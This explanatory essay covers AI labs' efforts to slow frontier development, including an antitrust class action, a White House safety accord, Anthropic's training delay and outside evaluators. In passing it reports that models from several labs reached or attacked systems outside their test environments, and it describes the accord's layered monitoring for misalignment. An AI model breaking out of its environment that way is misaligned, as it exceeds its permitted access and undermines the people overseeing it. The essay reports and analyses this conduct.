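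An agreement to improve a product more slowly has a similar effect on quality. If four companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot and agree to improve their chatbots half as fast, subscribers will pay the same price for a worse product than they would have had if the companies had competed.

Four consumers made roughly this argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action filed in federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's merged company, SpaceXAI, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the slowdown and three times any losses. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. No court had ruled on their claims by 21 September, when AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google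 made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the case.

Antitrust plaintiffs often need leaked emails to prove that competitors made a deal, but Stan notes that this complaint relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that companies would need a legal waiver for some conversations about safety, and the complaint uses this as evidence that the companies knew the risk they were taking.

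The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are fake, and sincere fears may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not justify an agreement by saying that competition was harmful.

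The AI companies still have reasonable answers to the complaint. Agreeing in public that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing on how much or when, and the statements in the complaint don't seem to specify either. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI announced a large set of new products on 29 September, including a personal assistant.

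A company can lawfully slow down by itself, because this part of the Act covers only agreements. This is a problem for companies in an assurance game, because the clearest way to reassure one another is through a public offer and a public acceptance, which the plaintiffs call an illegal agreement.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without breaking the law. The government would have to permit the talks but would not have to take part in them. Without a waiver, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say nothing to its rivals about how fast it is moving, even if all of them thought the pace was dangerous. The main argument for a waiver is that competition can hurt the public when the danger falls on people who never bought the product.

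In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf had made a related complaint that Amodei's earlier proposals would all benefit Anthropic.

Whether an exemption would protect the leading companies depends on which companies have to slow down. If every developer has to slow down by the same proportion, the current leaders will probably stay ahead, and they could also spend less on research while charging the same prices. If only the leaders slow down, they give smaller companies a chance to catch up.

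The government could reduce the risk of abuse by sending an official to the talks and forbidding discussion of prices or release dates. But a slowdown is largely an agreement about when to train and release models, so a waiver that protected customers might be too narrow to allow one.

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe either. According to Constantin, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only comparable guidance on standards that competitors set together covers sustainability.

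A law ordering every company to slow down would avoid most of these problems. A company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its rivals, and it doesn't need to trust them as much if the government can punish them for cheating.

### The White House accord

Trump supported a form of self-regulation. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

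*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should test whether this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should test it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

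Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. The companies therefore had reasons to want better controls even without a promise from their rivals.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. It mentions that laws might eventually be sensible. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Huang opposes a slowdown but could sign the accord because it sets no limit on speed.

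The accord's last layer may be its most useful. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models attacked outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's problem was that its executives did not act on what they heard. Directors who receive the reports themselves would have a chance to overrule the executives.

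The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's approval may make these meetings less risky, but it doesn't suspend the Sherman Act, and consumers can still sue.

### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic then acted without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to areas such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

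He also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improved. That could protect the public from a dangerous model, but it also makes Anthropic's progress harder for competitors to see.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

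These steps may slow the field very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does all of its rivals' work.

The six-week delay could still set Anthropic back against its competitors, since it is longer than the 30 days that separated its summer flagship from OpenAI's. A company that slows down alone may therefore lose its place in the race while giving the world only a few more days, which is the problem the employees described in July.

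Investors did not seem worried by the announcement: Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading afterwards, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that shareholders punish any company that delays a model.

The waiting period might achieve more, because it applies to every new frontier model, whereas the training delay happens once. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, about a third of a year. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

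The mathematician Olle Häggström was even more critical of the offer. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he concluded that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with its goal. He and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so they believe an international agreement is probably necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without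 losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

He did propose a law that would go further than Anthropic's own steps. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

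Other parts of Amodei's proposal count against the charge that he wants rules that protect Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his view that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also thinks that a company that obeys the law should still be liable if it carelessly causes harm. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

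OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails that day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Altman and Brockman had already asked all the labs in November to accept shared limits on capability. Such limits would slow OpenAI down only if its rivals accepted them too, so the request is consistent with wanting either to slow down or to keep going. In September Altman had said he would delay OpenAI's share listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

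### Evaluators instead of trust

An embedded evaluator may be able to tell a company whether a rival is keeping its promises, and perhaps how fast that rival is progressing, but it can't make the company think better of the rival's motives.

Anthropic gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin. Amodei wrote that they had begun work by 30 November. OpenAI announced its pilot with four outside organisations about two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic. The White House accord calls for the other signatories to have an independent auditor or evaluator, which could mean occasional visits rather than a permanent place in the office.

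The most informative result so far is METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a rival that relied on that report would have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

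But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but rivals have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check its reasoning.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

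According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

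The two accounts are partly compatible, since the researchers could have broken a rule about confidential information while raising a legitimate concern with an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an evaluator without permission.

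An evaluator shared by several companies could compare their pace directly, but it might also create a legal problem. Courts can treat a go-between as part of an illegal agreement, so an evaluator that told each company whether the others were slowing down might prompt another lawsuit.

### Which steps did rivals match?

| Step | Who acted first | Have rivals matched it? | What have outsiders confirmed? |
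|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause in some training, August** | OpenAI | No joint pause followed | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| **Embedded evaluators, September** | Anthropic | OpenAI promised to, then announced a pilot | METR has published findings based on Anthropic's internal data |
| **Controls and audits, September** | Six companies together | They all signed at once | Little in public so far |
| **Six-week training delay, November** | Anthropic | Apparently not | Little in public so far |
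| **14-day wait, November** | Anthropic | Apparently not | Too early to test |

Rivals have mainly matched the steps that let outsiders examine a company, which barely slow development. Each company that paused or delayed training did so alone. Anthropic's November steps were only days old at the start of December, so OpenAI and Google could still match them.

Anthropic's training delay should be fairly easy to check, because pretraining a frontier model takes a lot of computing power for a long time. It is harder to know whether Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. Companies often miss their deadlines, and one that was running late could present the delay as a safety measure. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's plans from the autumn could rule this out.

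The 14-day wait is harder to check. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but it may use the model for other work. Better software for running experiments, for example, helps safety researchers and also speeds up work on the next model. An evaluator would need to see which models the staff used, what they used them for and who used the results.
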